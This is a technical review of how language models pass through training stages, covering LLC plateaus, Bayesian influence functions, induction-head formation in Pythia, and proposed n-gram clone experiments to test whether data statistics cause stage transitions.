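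A one-layer model is a more direct reason for caution about matching stages to statistics. Its predictions were also closest to bigram frequencies at step 900, and position information and common n-grams became important at the same checkpoint. But step 900 was the second stage boundary in this model, because the LLC curve had an earlier plateau at about step 400 and fell between the two steps. The group did not investigate this fall closely. Both models learned bigrams at the same step, but after a different number of stages.

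The group also trained a transformer with about 50,000 weights on artificial regression problems. Each input contained examples of a hidden linear rule, and the model had to apply the rule to a new case. In the first 1,000 steps, it learned to ignore the examples and make the best prediction for an average rule. By step 40,000, it had learned to infer the rule from the examples. So far this resembles the language model, which also learned a fixed prediction before learning to use the context.

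The LLC then fell through two more stages, which lasted until step 320,000. The model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, and many of the weights in its normalisation layers shrank to almost zero. These stages seem to reflect specialisation and simplification more than the learning of a new statistic. The boundaries also depend on the measurement. The group could detect only one of this model's four boundaries when they used the curvature of the loss instead of the LLC.

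### Tracking individual heads and datasets

A single LLC value for the whole model can hide changes in its individual parts. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) therefore refines the LLC in two ways. The weight-refined version varies the weights of one attention head and keeps all other weights fixed. The data-refined version measures the loss on different text, such as computer code. The two can be combined.

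They applied these measures to the same two-layer language model. The curves of its 16 heads looked alike at first and then separated. When an algorithm grouped the curves by shape, the groups matched the functions that the researchers had identified independently, such as attending to the preceding token or acting as an induction head. At the end of training, heads that followed a simple rule had low values. In the second layer, heads tended to have higher values the more multigrams they had memorised. (A multigram is a common sequence of tokens that may have gaps in it.)

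The model's two induction heads ended with almost the same weight-refined value, but one had a much higher value when the researchers measured the loss on code. Switching that head off harmed performance most on repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters. In-context learning also developed at different times in the two heads, so the single stage from step 8,500 to 17,000 covers at least two developments.

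Wang and colleagues then tested whether the third stage marks a move away from simpler statistics. They generated text with a one-layer transformer, which can predict bigrams and simple multigrams but can't combine heads from different layers. Early in training, each head's LLC on this text was similar to its LLC on real text. The two values began to diverge between steps 6,500 and 8,500, and the researchers interpret this divergence as a relative loss of information about simple multigrams.

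Experiments on brackets support this interpretation. One head in the second layer specialised in predicting closing brackets. By the end of training, it depended on information from the first-layer multigram heads to match nested brackets, but hardly at all for unnested ones. The first-layer heads had apparently stopped predicting some simple sequences and begun to support the second layer. The displacement of simple multigrams may therefore explain the fall in the overall LLC in the third stage, although so far the main evidence for this is the timing.

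All these results rely on estimates of quantities whose true values are unknown for transformers. The researchers trust the ranking of the heads more than the estimated values.

### Stages defined by the geometry of representations

Since 2025, several groups have defined stages in larger language models by other means. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, used the internal activity at the last token of a text. Over thousands of texts, this activity varies more in some directions than in others. If pᵢ is the share of the variance in direction i, the effective rank is

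exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Two directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 2, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.38. A higher effective rank means the model spreads information over more directions.

In Pythia and OLMo-2, the effective rank fell sharply at the start of training, then rose to two or three times its earlier value, and then fell again. Li and colleagues call these periods the warmup, entropy-seeking and compression-seeking phases. The initial fall happened while the learning rate was increasing, so the training schedule may have determined when the first phase ended.

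To compare the phases with n-gram learning, the group used a predictor that finds the longest stretch of the preceding text that also occurs in the corpus, then counts what followed it there. On their test questions, 72% of these stretches were at most four tokens long. Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion parameters resembled this predictor most towards the end of the second phase, and the resemblance then stayed level or declined slightly. Accuracy on one set of factual questions rose suddenly at about the time of this peak, but on multiple-choice science questions it improved steadily through both phases.

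The second boundary therefore comes roughly when the models stop becoming more like a short n-gram predictor. But the phases may have another explanation, because the group reproduced all three in a much simpler model, a linear classifier. This required some classes to be more frequent than others and the model to have fewer internal dimensions than there were classes. The frequent classes separated first, and the third phase began when the rare ones started to separate. The classifier had no sequences of different lengths to learn, so its phases did not depend on moving to longer n-grams. The group describe their findings as primarily correlational.

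*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) also divides the training of Pythia and the newer OLMo3 into three stages, but defines them by how stable the token embeddings are. The embeddings are noisy at first, then move quickly towards their final form, and finally stabilize. The models learned word forms and syntax before their embeddings had stable meanings. This progression also runs from simpler to more complex knowledge, but it doesn't correspond directly to a ranking of statistics by order.

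### Features that appear during training

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) tracked individual features, which are directions in a model's internal activity that respond to a recognisable pattern. They used a crosscoder, a tool that breaks the activity at many checkpoints into one shared list of features. Each feature has a direction and strength at each checkpoint, which shows when it appears, changes direction or fades.

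In the smallest Pythia model they studied, with 160 million parameters, most features changed direction so much at around step 1,000 that their directions before and after were almost unrelated. Many new features also started to form then. The researchers distinguish a statistical learning phase from a feature learning phase, and consider their results consistent with earlier accounts of two-stage training.

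In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, features that respond to the preceding token appeared at around steps 1,000 to 5,000, and induction features mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The two kinds of head formed in the same order in Hoogland's much smaller model. The group also used another language model to rate the complexity of 100 features from the smaller Pythia. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31, so complexity accounted for about 10% of the variation in timing.

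*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applied a similar tool to pairs and triplets of checkpoints. The features present in Pythia at both 1 billion and 4 billion tokens of training (roughly steps 500 and 2,000) included simple detectors for word endings such as "-ans" and "-ists". So some features specific to single tokens or word pieces persisted past the turning point that Ge and colleagues found.

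Some features emerged abruptly and others gradually, so even a clear turning point in the average need not be a sharp boundary for any particular feature. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the geometry of representations, describing a smooth transition from learning general structure to memorising particular examples.

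### The timing of changes in Pythia

Several of these studies used Pythia, so we can compare their dates, although they covered models of different sizes:

| Step | Change | Where researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| 64–256 | Loss on text sampled from unigram and bigram predictors reaches its first low | Predictions |
| 512–1,600 | The output table reorganises | Weights |
| About 1,000 | Most features change direction | Internal activity |
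| 1,430 | The learning-rate warm-up ends | Training schedule |
| 1,000–5,000 | Previous-token features appear | Internal activity |
| About 4,000 | The bigram subnetwork gives its best bigram predictions | Part of the network |
| 10,000–100,000 | Most induction features appear | Internal activity |

The second and fourth rows come from *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which tracked how Pythia's output table changed during training.

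The main changes in the weights and features came after the models' predictions had been closest to unigram and bigram text. On this evidence, Pythia was moving beyond the simplest corpus statistics at the turning point near step 1,000, and those statistics must have begun to shape its predictions several hundred steps earlier. Similarly, Hoogland's model stopped approaching bigram frequencies at the step 900 boundary.

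There is also no single step at which Pythia learned bigrams or in-context patterns, because the step depends on how learning is measured. The bigram subnetwork performed best long after the full model's predictions were closest to bigram predictions. Belrose and colleagues saw signs of in-context learning in Pythia's largest model by step 1,000, long before most induction features appeared in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Those features came from a single middle layer, and induction is only one form of in-context learning, so the findings don't contradict each other.

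He and colleagues showed one reason for such differences. By step 512 in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, a linear probe could tell almost perfectly whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, but the model's choice between verb forms such as "is" and "are" was still no better than chance. The information was present, but the output table could not yet turn it into a prediction. Every date based on a model's predictions, including all those from the n-gram comparisons, may therefore be later than when the model first had the information.

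For bigrams, the output table is probably part of what the model learns, since Im and colleagues found that the table starts out as a record of bigram statistics. For longer patterns, a slow output table could delay the visible sign of learning without delaying the learning itself.

### How well each definition matches a statistic

| Study | How it defines a boundary | Statistic or pattern that matches | Strength of the match |
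|---|---|---|---|
| Michaelov and colleagues | Change in the weights of unigram and 5-gram scores | Unigrams, then 5-grams | Automatic, because n-grams define the phases |
| Hoogland and colleagues, two-layer model | Plateau in the LLC | Bigrams at step 900, then common 3-grams and 4-grams | Close for bigrams, looser for longer n-grams, none for the last stage |
| Hoogland and colleagues, one-layer model | Plateau in the LLC | Bigrams at step 900 | Close, but an earlier boundary has no known match |
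| Wang and colleagues | Hoogland's stages, with an LLC for each head | Simple multigrams decline from the third stage | Moderate, with support from experiments on brackets |
| Li and colleagues | Rise or fall in effective rank | Resemblance to short n-grams peaks near the second boundary | Moderate |
| Ge and colleagues | Change in the direction of features | Preceding token, then induction | Loose, because features of each kind appear over thousands of steps |
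| He and colleagues | Reorganisation of the output table | Broad word categories become detectable in the table | Close in time, but not a match with n-gram order |

Stage boundaries most clearly match the learning of bigrams or other short sequences early in training. In these studies, no boundary defined without using n-grams separates the learning of 3-grams from that of 4-grams, although Michaelov's group found separate peaks for the two in every model. The later steps are either too gradual to produce a boundary or too small compared with everything else that is changing.

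Artificial languages allow a more exact comparison, because researchers can calculate every statistic in advance. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) trained transformers on one such language, built from nested phrases. At first the models used only bigram and trigram statistics, and only their first layers were active. Later, the middle layers began to represent the largest phrases, and the layers after them gradually refined the prediction. The statistics the models used changed at the same time as their internal workings, but this language was much simpler than real text.

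### Why a match in time is weak evidence

A stage boundary can coincide with the learning of a new statistic without either explaining the other. Hoogland's group set their boundaries first and then searched for measurements that changed in each stage. A language model changes in many ways at once, so such a search is likely to find something. An event placed at random on a logarithmic scale from step 100 to step 50,000 would have about a 30% chance of falling within a factor of 1.3 of one of their four boundaries. The match at step 900 is more convincing than a single coincidence of this kind, because several related measurements changed there in both the one-layer and the two-layer model. The revised paper of 2025 has the word "drives" in its title, but it presents its results as preliminary evidence of a link and leaves the question of cause to future work.

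Changes are especially close together early in training. In Pythia, the output table reorganises, most features change direction and the learning-rate warm-up ends within about 1,100 steps of one another. A stage boundary in this period could reflect any of these changes or a common cause.

He and colleagues tested one possible cause directly. They trained models with 31 million parameters on the same data in the same order, from the same initial weights, and changed only the learning rate of the output table. The typical feature of the table was strongest at step 128 with a quarter of the normal rate, at step 64 with the normal rate, and at step 32 with four times the normal rate. Halving the warm-up didn't change this timing. The final losses were within 0.06 nats of one another, although each setting had only one run. The statistics of the data were identical throughout, so they can't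 have caused the difference in timing.

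## Does the data being learned cause a stage to begin?

Researchers can reverse He and colleagues' experiment by changing the data and keeping the training method fixed. If a stage begins because the model has started to learn a certain statistic, strengthening or removing that statistic in the data should change when the stage begins. Retraining a model for every possible change to its data would take far too much compute, so researchers use training-data attribution to estimate which examples matter, then retrain a few models to check.

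The usual attribution tool, the influence function, estimates how the loss on example j would change if training example i had slightly more weight:

influence of i on j = −gⱼ · H⁻¹ · gᵢ

Here gᵢ and gⱼ are the gradients of the two losses, and H, the Hessian, is a table of the curvatures of the total loss. All three describe the finished model, so an example that helps early in training and does harm later gets only one score. The formula also doesn't account for the order in which the model saw its data, as Lee and colleagues point out. It therefore can't show whether an example had its effect at the start of a stage.

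Another problem is that H⁻¹ exists only if the loss curves in every direction, and neural networks have many directions in which the loss hardly changes. For a model with one weight, where both gradients are 1, the score is −0.5 if the curvature is 2, −1,000 if it is 0.001, and undefined if it is zero. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to the curvature, but in a flat direction the score then depends on the constant. A constant of 0.1 gives −10, and 0.01 gives −100.

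### An influence score for every checkpoint

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) replaces the single finished model with a probability distribution over many settings of the weights. The Bayesian influence function (BIF) is the negative covariance of the two losses over that distribution:

BIF(i, j) = −Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ)

If the settings that have high loss on example i also tend to have high loss on example j, the covariance is positive and the BIF is negative. This means that more weight on i would lower the loss on j, so i helps the model learn j.

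The formula follows from what extra weight does in Bayesian learning. Giving example i a small extra weight δ multiplies the probability of each setting by e^(−δℓᵢ), which is about 1 − δℓᵢ. After rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1, the average loss on j has changed by about

−δ × (E[ℓᵢℓⱼ] − E[ℓᵢ]E[ℓⱼ])

and the part in brackets is the covariance. For example, suppose two settings are equally likely, with losses of 1 and 3 on example i and 2 and 4 on example j. The covariance is 7 − 2 × 3 = 1, so an extra weight of 0.1 on i should lower the average loss on j by about 0.1. The exact calculation raises the probability of the first setting to 55% and lowers the average loss on j from 3 to 2.90.

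To estimate the BIF, Lee and colleagues take the same kind of random walk around a checkpoint that Hoogland's group used for the LLC, and record the loss on every example along the way. This requires no Hessian and works at any checkpoint. For examples the model has not yet seen, the BIF estimates the effect of introducing them. The ordinary influence function is the leading term of the BIF when the assumptions behind the ordinary function hold.

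### Why influence should peak between two solutions

In singular learning theory, a stage boundary is a time when the probability moves from one solution to another. Let p be the probability of the new solution. Example i has an average loss of a₀ under the old solution and a₁ under the new one, and example j has average losses of b₀ and b₁. The law of total covariance splits the covariance of the two losses into a part within the solutions and a part between them:

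Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ) = (1 − p)C₀ + pC₁ + p(1 − p)(a₀ − a₁)(b₀ − b₁)

C₀ and C₁ are the covariances within the old and new solutions. To derive the last term, compare each solution's average loss with the overall average. For example i, the old solution lies p(a₀ − a₁) above the overall average and the new one lies (1 − p)(a₀ − a₁) below it. The same holds for j. Multiplying the deviations for i and j and averaging over the two solutions gives

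[(1 − p)p² + p(1 − p)²] × (a₀ − a₁)(b₀ − b₁)

and the square bracket simplifies to p(1 − p). This is largest, at 0.25, when the two solutions are equally likely.

Now suppose that the new solution lowers the loss on i from 3.0 to 1.0 and the loss on j from 2.5 to 1.0. The between-phase term is then 3p(1 − p). Let the covariance within each solution be −0.1, so that i slightly harms j as long as the model stays with one solution:

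| Probability of the new solution | Between-phase term | BIF |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | +0.07 |
| 0.10 | 0.27 | −0.17 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.65 |
| 0.90 | 0.27 | −0.17 |
| 0.99 | 0.03 | +0.07 |

The influence changes sign twice and is strongest halfway through the transition. It is largest for the examples on which the two solutions differ most. A peak in influence can therefore identify the examples that characterise a transition, but it doesn't show that they cause it.

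The peak is also not guaranteed. If C₀ and C₁ are very different, their contribution can hide it. Like the free-energy argument, this one concerns an ideal Bayesian learner rather than gradient descent. A random walk that stays close to a checkpoint can detect the between-phase term only if it can reach both solutions.

### Dogs, cats and sparrows

Lee and colleagues first tested the prediction on their two-layer linear network, which had to learn 15 features of eight living things. The network learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then dogs from cats.

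The influence of "dog" on "sparrow" changed sign. While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, more weight on "dog" lowered its loss on "sparrow", since both are animals. Once it began to separate mammals from birds, more weight on "dog" raised that loss. The harmful influence of "dog" on another item peaked when the network's internal representations of the two began to separate. This happened later for "cat" than for "sparrow", because dogs and cats are both mammals.

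The BIF results agreed with a formula derived from the network's equations and with retraining, in which the researchers trained the network without "dog" and compared the losses over time. For the plot, they chose the BIF settings that best matched retraining, so some of the agreement reflects that choice.

They then removed "dog" for only 100 passes through the data, starting at different points in the 10,000-pass run. Removing it around pass 3,000, when the BIF was at its negative peak, harmed the learning of "cat" most. Removing it around pass 6,000, when the BIF was at its positive peak, helped most. For "sparrow", the critical time came earlier.

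So the same example can have opposite effects at two points in one run, which a single final score would not show. But the experiment measured the loss on another item during the removal, not when the next stage began. It also can't test whether a move to a higher order starts a stage, because every distinction in this dataset is second-order.

### Repeated tokens in Pythia

For language, Lee and colleagues sorted tokens into classes by their role in the text, such as opening brackets, closing brackets, word endings and induction tokens (those that complete a pair of tokens already seen in the context). They then averaged the BIF between classes at checkpoints of the 14-million-parameter Pythia, using correlations instead of covariances because correlations were more stable.

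The influence of induction tokens on one another began to change around step 128, strengthened until about step 30,000, and then declined. Opening and closing brackets had a positive influence on each other very early in training, but this influence soon became negative as the model learned to tell them apart.

Step 128 is surprisingly early for induction. Pythia's predictions are closest to word and word-pair frequencies around then, and most induction features appear much later in the larger model that Ge's group studied. A word pair that occurs twice in a short text is often also common in the corpus, so some of the early change may reflect word-pair frequencies in the corpus, although the researchers interpret it as the beginning of induction.

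A second measurement avoids this problem. The group trained another model of the same size, saved it every 100 steps, and tested it on random tokens followed by an exact repeat. Corpus frequencies do not help a model predict such text. The correlation between losses on the repeated tokens of different sequences rose suddenly and then levelled off, while the correlation between unrepeated tokens stayed low. But the attention heads had started to behave like induction heads just before the rise, so in this run, at least, the change had already begun when the influence signal appeared.

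### Changing the weight of induction tokens

To test cause and effect, the group trained a 3-million-parameter transformer and multiplied the loss on induction tokens by four during a single 500-step window. Every run had the same initial weights and data order. In the unaltered run, induction heads formed at around step 7,000.

| Steps with extra weight | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|
| 0–500 or 1,000–1,500 | Later, or no stable heads at all |
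| 2,000–2,500 | About the same timing |
| 3,000–3,500 | Earlier |
| 4,000–4,500 or 5,000–5,500 | Earlier, with a rapid rise during the window and heads by about step 5,000 at the earliest |

In the unaltered run, the BIF between induction tokens fell slowly for 2,000 steps and then quickly. Extra weight helped only during the quick fall, so the BIF was a useful guide to when the intervention would work. However, all the runs started from the same initial weights, and with different ones the quick fall might have begun at a different step.

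Interference may explain why more practice delays the skill. Lee and colleagues describe an early period of interference, when learning from some induction tokens harms performance on others. This may happen because a model with no attention head for finding the preceding token can improve on repeated pairs only by other means, such as memorising them, and the resulting weights may then hinder later learning.

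Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, got a different result with continuous reweighting. They used the two-layer architecture from Hoogland's study and weighted the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit by 0, 1, 2 or 4 from the first step onwards, training four models at each weight. A weight of 0 almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Weights of 2 and 4 made them form earlier and become stronger, and models with a weight of 4 often had three induction heads instead of one or two.

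Their models also had extra weight on these tokens in the early period, when it did harm in the other experiment. The two findings are compatible if extra weight during the receptive period more than offsets the early interference. Lee's group also selected tokens differently from Wang and Murfet, using a fixed rule. Wang and Murfet measured how each attention head in a trained model would respond to extra weight on each token, then selected tokens using the main response pattern that involved the induction circuit. Removing those tokens also changed the heads' responses to word parts, numbers and opening brackets, so the intervention affected more than induction.

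The same study tested the theory that links stages to the LLC. Transformers had to judge whether strings of brackets were correctly nested, but the training data also fitted a simpler counting rule, that the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal. Wang and Murfet added strings that raised the LLC of the nesting solution, as they expected, and all 100 models trained on the new data learned the counting rule. Other strings, meant to raise the LLC of the counting solution, lowered the LLC of both solutions, but lowered it more for nesting, and more models learned nesting. The training data can evidently determine which of two solutions a model reaches. In these tests, the relative LLC predicted which solution would become more common, even when the individual LLCs changed unexpectedly.

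### Does the data trigger the stage or only set its pace?

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, traced induction heads to natural training examples in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They adapted the influence function to one attention head at a time and applied it during the period when the heads form, which avoids the limits of a single final score. The most influential examples were highly repetitive and included XML, LaTeX, lists of database entries and strings of meaningless characters.

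Deleting these examples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or held back the formation of induction heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Deleting or duplicating the same number of random examples had almost no effect. The altered models still reached similar induction scores eventually. Wang and Murfet's zero-weight models did not, probably because they lost nearly all strong induction tokens and not just the most influential examples.

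Chen and colleagues found that the influential examples were spread evenly through the training data, whereas they should cluster just before the change if particular examples triggered it. Influential examples from steps 1,000–1,100 or 1,900–2,000 also worked when the researchers moved them to steps 1,400–1,500, and induction scores continued to rise even with 95% of the examples in the window masked out. They conclude that the model accumulates evidence steadily and that the most useful examples make the change happen sooner. This doesn't conflict with the timed reweighting results, because Chen's group varied which part of the corpus the examples came from, while Lee's group varied when they applied the extra weight.

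Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, separated the onset of induction heads from their speed of growth. On natural text, a higher share of passages with repeated word pairs made the heads grow faster once they had started, but did not significantly change when they started. At the lowest share they tested, no heads formed. The onset depended on the batch size B (sequences per step) and the context size C (tokens per sequence):

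steps before onset ≈ e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

With a context of 1,024 tokens, the formula puts the onset at about 2,800 steps for a batch of 16 and 1,300 for a batch of 128. The onset therefore changes substantially with batch size even when the text comes from the same source, while model size made no significant difference. A stage may require certain regularities in the data, but when it begins may depend mainly on how training presents them.

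### Why the n-gram stages remain untested

All these interventions target induction, a statistic of the context. They don't show whether learning the corpus's bigrams ends the first stage in Hoogland's model, or whether learning its trigrams starts another. Most experiments on the n-gram stages themselves use artificial data.

Edelman and colleagues came closest to removing a lower-order statistic. When they made token frequencies uninformative, the model learned the in-context bigram solution sooner. The same happened in intermediate cases, where the frequencies carried little information. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) trained transformers on a mixture of sequences in which each token depended on either the previous token or the previous three. Increasing the share of simpler sequences delayed learning of the four-token statistics, though larger batches partly offset the delay. Both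 results concern frequencies that the model estimates from its context.

The closest evidence for natural text comes from Chan and colleagues, who found that evening out the frequencies of country names weakened an early preference for frequent names. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) used n-gram counts to predict the training step at which models learn individual facts. Its predictions were typically within a factor of two of the actual step, and a randomised comparison indicated that the training data had a causal effect on timing. Neither study changed the n-grams of a whole corpus and recorded whether the stage boundaries moved.

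*Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021) trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on books and Wikipedia articles with the word order randomised, to find out how much pretraining depends on order. According to *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022), some versions of the shuffled text kept groups of two, three or four words together. In another version, every word was drawn at random according to its frequency in the whole corpus. Such corpora could be used to test whether the data being learned causes a stage to begin, but no published study appears to have done this.

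Aoyama and colleagues trained transformers on something close to a bigram clone, text sampled from the word-pair frequencies of a web corpus, and controlled how often a pair recurred within each sequence. When one token in ten repeated the start of an earlier pair, induction heads formed if the same continuation followed at least 30% of the time, but not if it followed 20% of the time or less. Realistic bigram frequencies therefore did not produce the induction stage without enough repetition in the context. In a further experiment, each token was independent of the one before it, apart from the imposed repeats. The study's main measure detected no induction heads there, although other measures showed partial signs of them. The experiments did not record when induction heads formed.

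### Interventions on the model's structure

Another approach is to change the mechanism instead of the data. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2024), by Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, studied masked language models in which attention heads that follow syntax appear abruptly. According to a summary by Chen, Luo and Pan, intervening during training changed both this attention structure and the models' behaviour.

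*Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that switching off an induction head in a finished model shows only that the model depends on the head at that checkpoint. To show that the head's formation caused an ability to develop, one has to interfere with that formation during training. Even this doesn't show which statistic of the data caused the head to form. Finding that out requires changing the data.

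### A test with n-gram clones

A decisive experiment could use Hoogland's two-layer language model, which has a known stage boundary near step 900 and takes about six hours to train. Separate runs, with the same initial weights and schedule, would train the model on real text and on unigram, bigram and trigram clones of that text, much as Refinetti's group trained classifiers on clones of images. A rule fixed in advance would locate the stage boundaries in every run from the LLC.

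If the stage boundaries follow the order of the statistics, the LLC curves for real text and the bigram clone should match until about step 900. After that, the model trained on the bigram clone has nothing more to learn and should stay on its plateau, while a model trained on the trigram clone should leave it. If the model trained on the bigram clone also goes through the later stages, longer n-grams can't be causing those stages.

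The clones are simple to build in principle. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) fitted unigram, bigram and trigram predictors to a set of sequences and sampled new training data from them. *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (2017) did the same with sequences of up to ten characters from the King James Bible. Hoogland's vocabulary of 5,000 tokens allows 25 million possible bigrams, so 5 billion tokens of text would contain each bigram 200 times on average. Most of the 125 billion possible trigrams would never occur, so a trigram clone would be less exact. With much longer n-grams, the sampler would copy whole passages of the original.

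The clones also lose most of the repetition found in real text, so the induction stage could disappear because of that loss rather than because of n-gram length. An extra set of clones should restore the repetition, as Aoyama and colleagues did.

Clones can show which statistics are enough for a stage, but not whether learning one statistic brings on the next stage. For that, the experimenter has to spare the model the work of learning the lower-order statistic while leaving the higher ones in the data. Setting the output biases to the log frequencies of the tokens does this for unigrams. In *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models*, translation models that started this way reached good scores sooner. For bigrams, one could adapt the method of *N-gram Is Back* (2022), in which a fixed n-gram predictor supplies part of the output and the neural network learns only what is left. The start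 of the next stage would then distinguish three possibilities:

| Next stage, with bigrams supplied | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Starts earlier | Learning bigrams had been holding it back |
| Starts later or never | The model builds on what it learns from bigrams |
| Starts at the same step | Something else sets the date |

A third set of runs would switch from the bigram clone to real text at step 500, 900, 2,000 or 5,000. If exposure to longer patterns starts the next stage, the stage should follow the switch whenever it happens. The delay between the two would also show whether extra training on bigrams helps the model reach that stage or, like the early weight on induction tokens, hinders it. Mixing clone and real text in different proportions would test whether the size of the shift depends on the amount of higher-order information. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal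 Language Tasks* (2026) uses a similar method on artificial languages, setting how many times a chosen event occurs in the corpus before training a model on it.

Each condition would need several random seeds, because the number of stages varied across Hoogland's runs. Each condition would also need a control that changes the data by a similar amount without changing the n-grams of interest. Eight conditions with five seeds each would take about 240 hours of training on one GPU. Measuring the LLC as densely as Hoogland's group did would take another 8,000 hours, so most measurements would probably have to be taken near the expected stage boundaries.

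## Is statistical order the real cause, or frequency and usefulness?

Even if the clone experiments showed that stages follow n-gram length, they wouldn't show that statistical order is the cause. A typical bigram involves fewer tokens than a typical trigram, but it also occurs more often, takes less text to estimate and improves predictions more. Any of these differences could make a network learn the bigram first.

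### Frequent patterns and rare ones

Biderman and colleagues suggest that networks may really be biased towards patterns that occur disproportionately often. Networks would then learn low-order patterns first only because nature, or the way people collect data, makes them common. They offer this as one way to unify the distributional simplicity bias with the preference for slowly varying functions, but don't test it.

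In text, the link between order and frequency is partly arithmetic. A word pair can't occur more often than either of its words, and a trigram can't occur more often than the pairs inside it. In images, the link depends on what the world looks like. Batterman and Woodward describe a 1990s study of photographs of trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park, where the power of the brightness variation fell roughly as the inverse square of its spatial frequency. Gradual changes in brightness across the picture therefore dominate, so nearby pixels tend to match. A network that favoured strong patterns would learn these pairwise regularities early, even if order itself had no effect.

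The word pair "of the" is far more common than the word "aardvark". If frequency determines what a model learns first, it should learn to produce "of the" before it learns how rare "aardvark" is. If statistical order does, it should learn the frequencies of all single words first. The GPT-2 models of Chang, Tu and Bergen fit the frequency account better. When their predictions were closest to plain word frequencies, most of their continuations already contained "of the first", although the sampling method exaggerated how common such phrases were.

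Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, show how frequency can produce a sequence without any difference in order. Their model is a single table of weights, with one entry for each pair of a current token i and a next token j. It trains with a squared-error loss, starts from zero and uses the whole dataset at every step. After t steps with step size η, the entry is

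P(j | i) × (1 − (1 − ηP(i))^t)

Every entry ends at the correct bigram probability, but the speed depends on P(i), the frequency of the current token. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the kth most common word is 1/k times as common as the most common one. If η is 1 divided by the frequency of the most common token, these are the times that the entries take to get halfway:

| Rank of the current token | Steps to get halfway |
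|---|---|
| 10 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 693 |
| 10,000 | 6,931 |

All these statistics are bigrams, so statistical order can't explain a thousandfold difference in when the model learns them. A shortage of examples can't explain it either, because the model has access to all the data from the start.

Frequency explains the learning order less well for images, where every example contributes to every statistical moment. In the experiment with cotton and lace by Ricci, Merger and Goldt, each picture had both amplitudes and phases, so the two kinds of information were equally frequent. The network still used the amplitudes, which carry the pairwise statistics, long before the phases. The amplitudes may have been the stronger clue, however.

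### Frequency without usefulness

A frequent pattern helps a model only if it improves predictions. Aoyama and colleagues separated the two in their experiments on text sampled from word-pair frequencies. They controlled how often a token A reappeared after an earlier "A B", which they call frequency, and how often B then followed, which they call reliability. Multiplying the two gives the share of tokens that complete a repeated pair, so different settings can contain the same number of repeats:

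| Frequency | Reliability | Tokens that complete a repeat | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 3% | Form |
| 30% | 10% | 3% | Do not form |

Across 60 models, the strength of the induction heads was more than twice as sensitive to reliability as to frequency. A bias towards frequent patterns doesn't predict this, because the completed pattern is equally common in both rows. However, the experiment recorded only whether induction heads formed by the end of training, not when.

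Usefulness could also account for the usual n-gram sequence. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook reports the perplexity of n-gram predictors that learned from 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the cross-entropy in bits, so a lower value is better:

| Predictor | Perplexity | Bits per word | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19,979 words equally likely | 19,979 | 14.3 | – |
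| Unigram | 962 | 9.9 | 4.4 |
| Bigram | 170 | 7.4 | 2.5 |
| Trigram | 109 | 6.8 | 0.6 |

Each extra token of context improves prediction less than the one before. A learner that always made the largest remaining improvement first would therefore learn unigrams, then bigrams, then trigrams, even if statistical order itself had no effect on it.

Gradient descent follows the slope of the loss at the current weights, not the size of the eventual improvement, so it can be slow to learn a useful pattern. In the Markov-chain experiments of Edelman and colleagues, switching to in-context bigrams would have lowered the loss substantially, but the transformers made little progress towards doing so for a long time. Usefulness can explain why a network learns a pattern at all, and it often predicts the order in which patterns are learned, but it doesn't predict when in training the network will learn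 each one.

### Would an n-gram counter learn in the same order?

Any learner must see a pattern several times before it can estimate how likely the pattern is. Longer n-grams are rarer, so a program that only counted n-grams would also learn short ones before long ones. The question is whether neural networks learn long n-grams later for this reason.

Pythia trains on about 2.1 million tokens per step. Its loss on unigram and bigram text reaches its first low between steps 64 and 256, after 134 to 537 million tokens. Even 537 million tokens is only about one for every five of the 2.5 billion possible bigrams, which seems to support the sample-size explanation.

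Word pairs are very unevenly distributed, though. A pair that makes up one in 100,000 of all pairs occurs about 21 times in a single Pythia step and more than 1,300 times by step 64. But if words were drawn independently according to Zipf's law, the rarest word in a vocabulary of 30,000 would follow itself about once in 100 billion tokens. (Kunstner and Bach give a figure of one billion, apparently without the constant that makes the frequencies add up to 1.) By step 64, Pythia has therefore trained on many examples of the pairs that most affect its loss, while many other pairs have not yet appeared.

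The newspaper figures give a rough estimate of how early in Pythia's training an ideal counter could use word pairs and triples. Thirty-eight million words are about 50 million tokens, the amount Pythia trains on in its first 25 steps. With that much *Wall Street Journal* text, a trigram predictor clearly beats a bigram predictor. The Pile is more varied, so a counter would probably need more of it to do as well. Even so, the counter should be making good use of word pairs, and probably of triples, while Pythia's predictions are still moving towards word frequencies.

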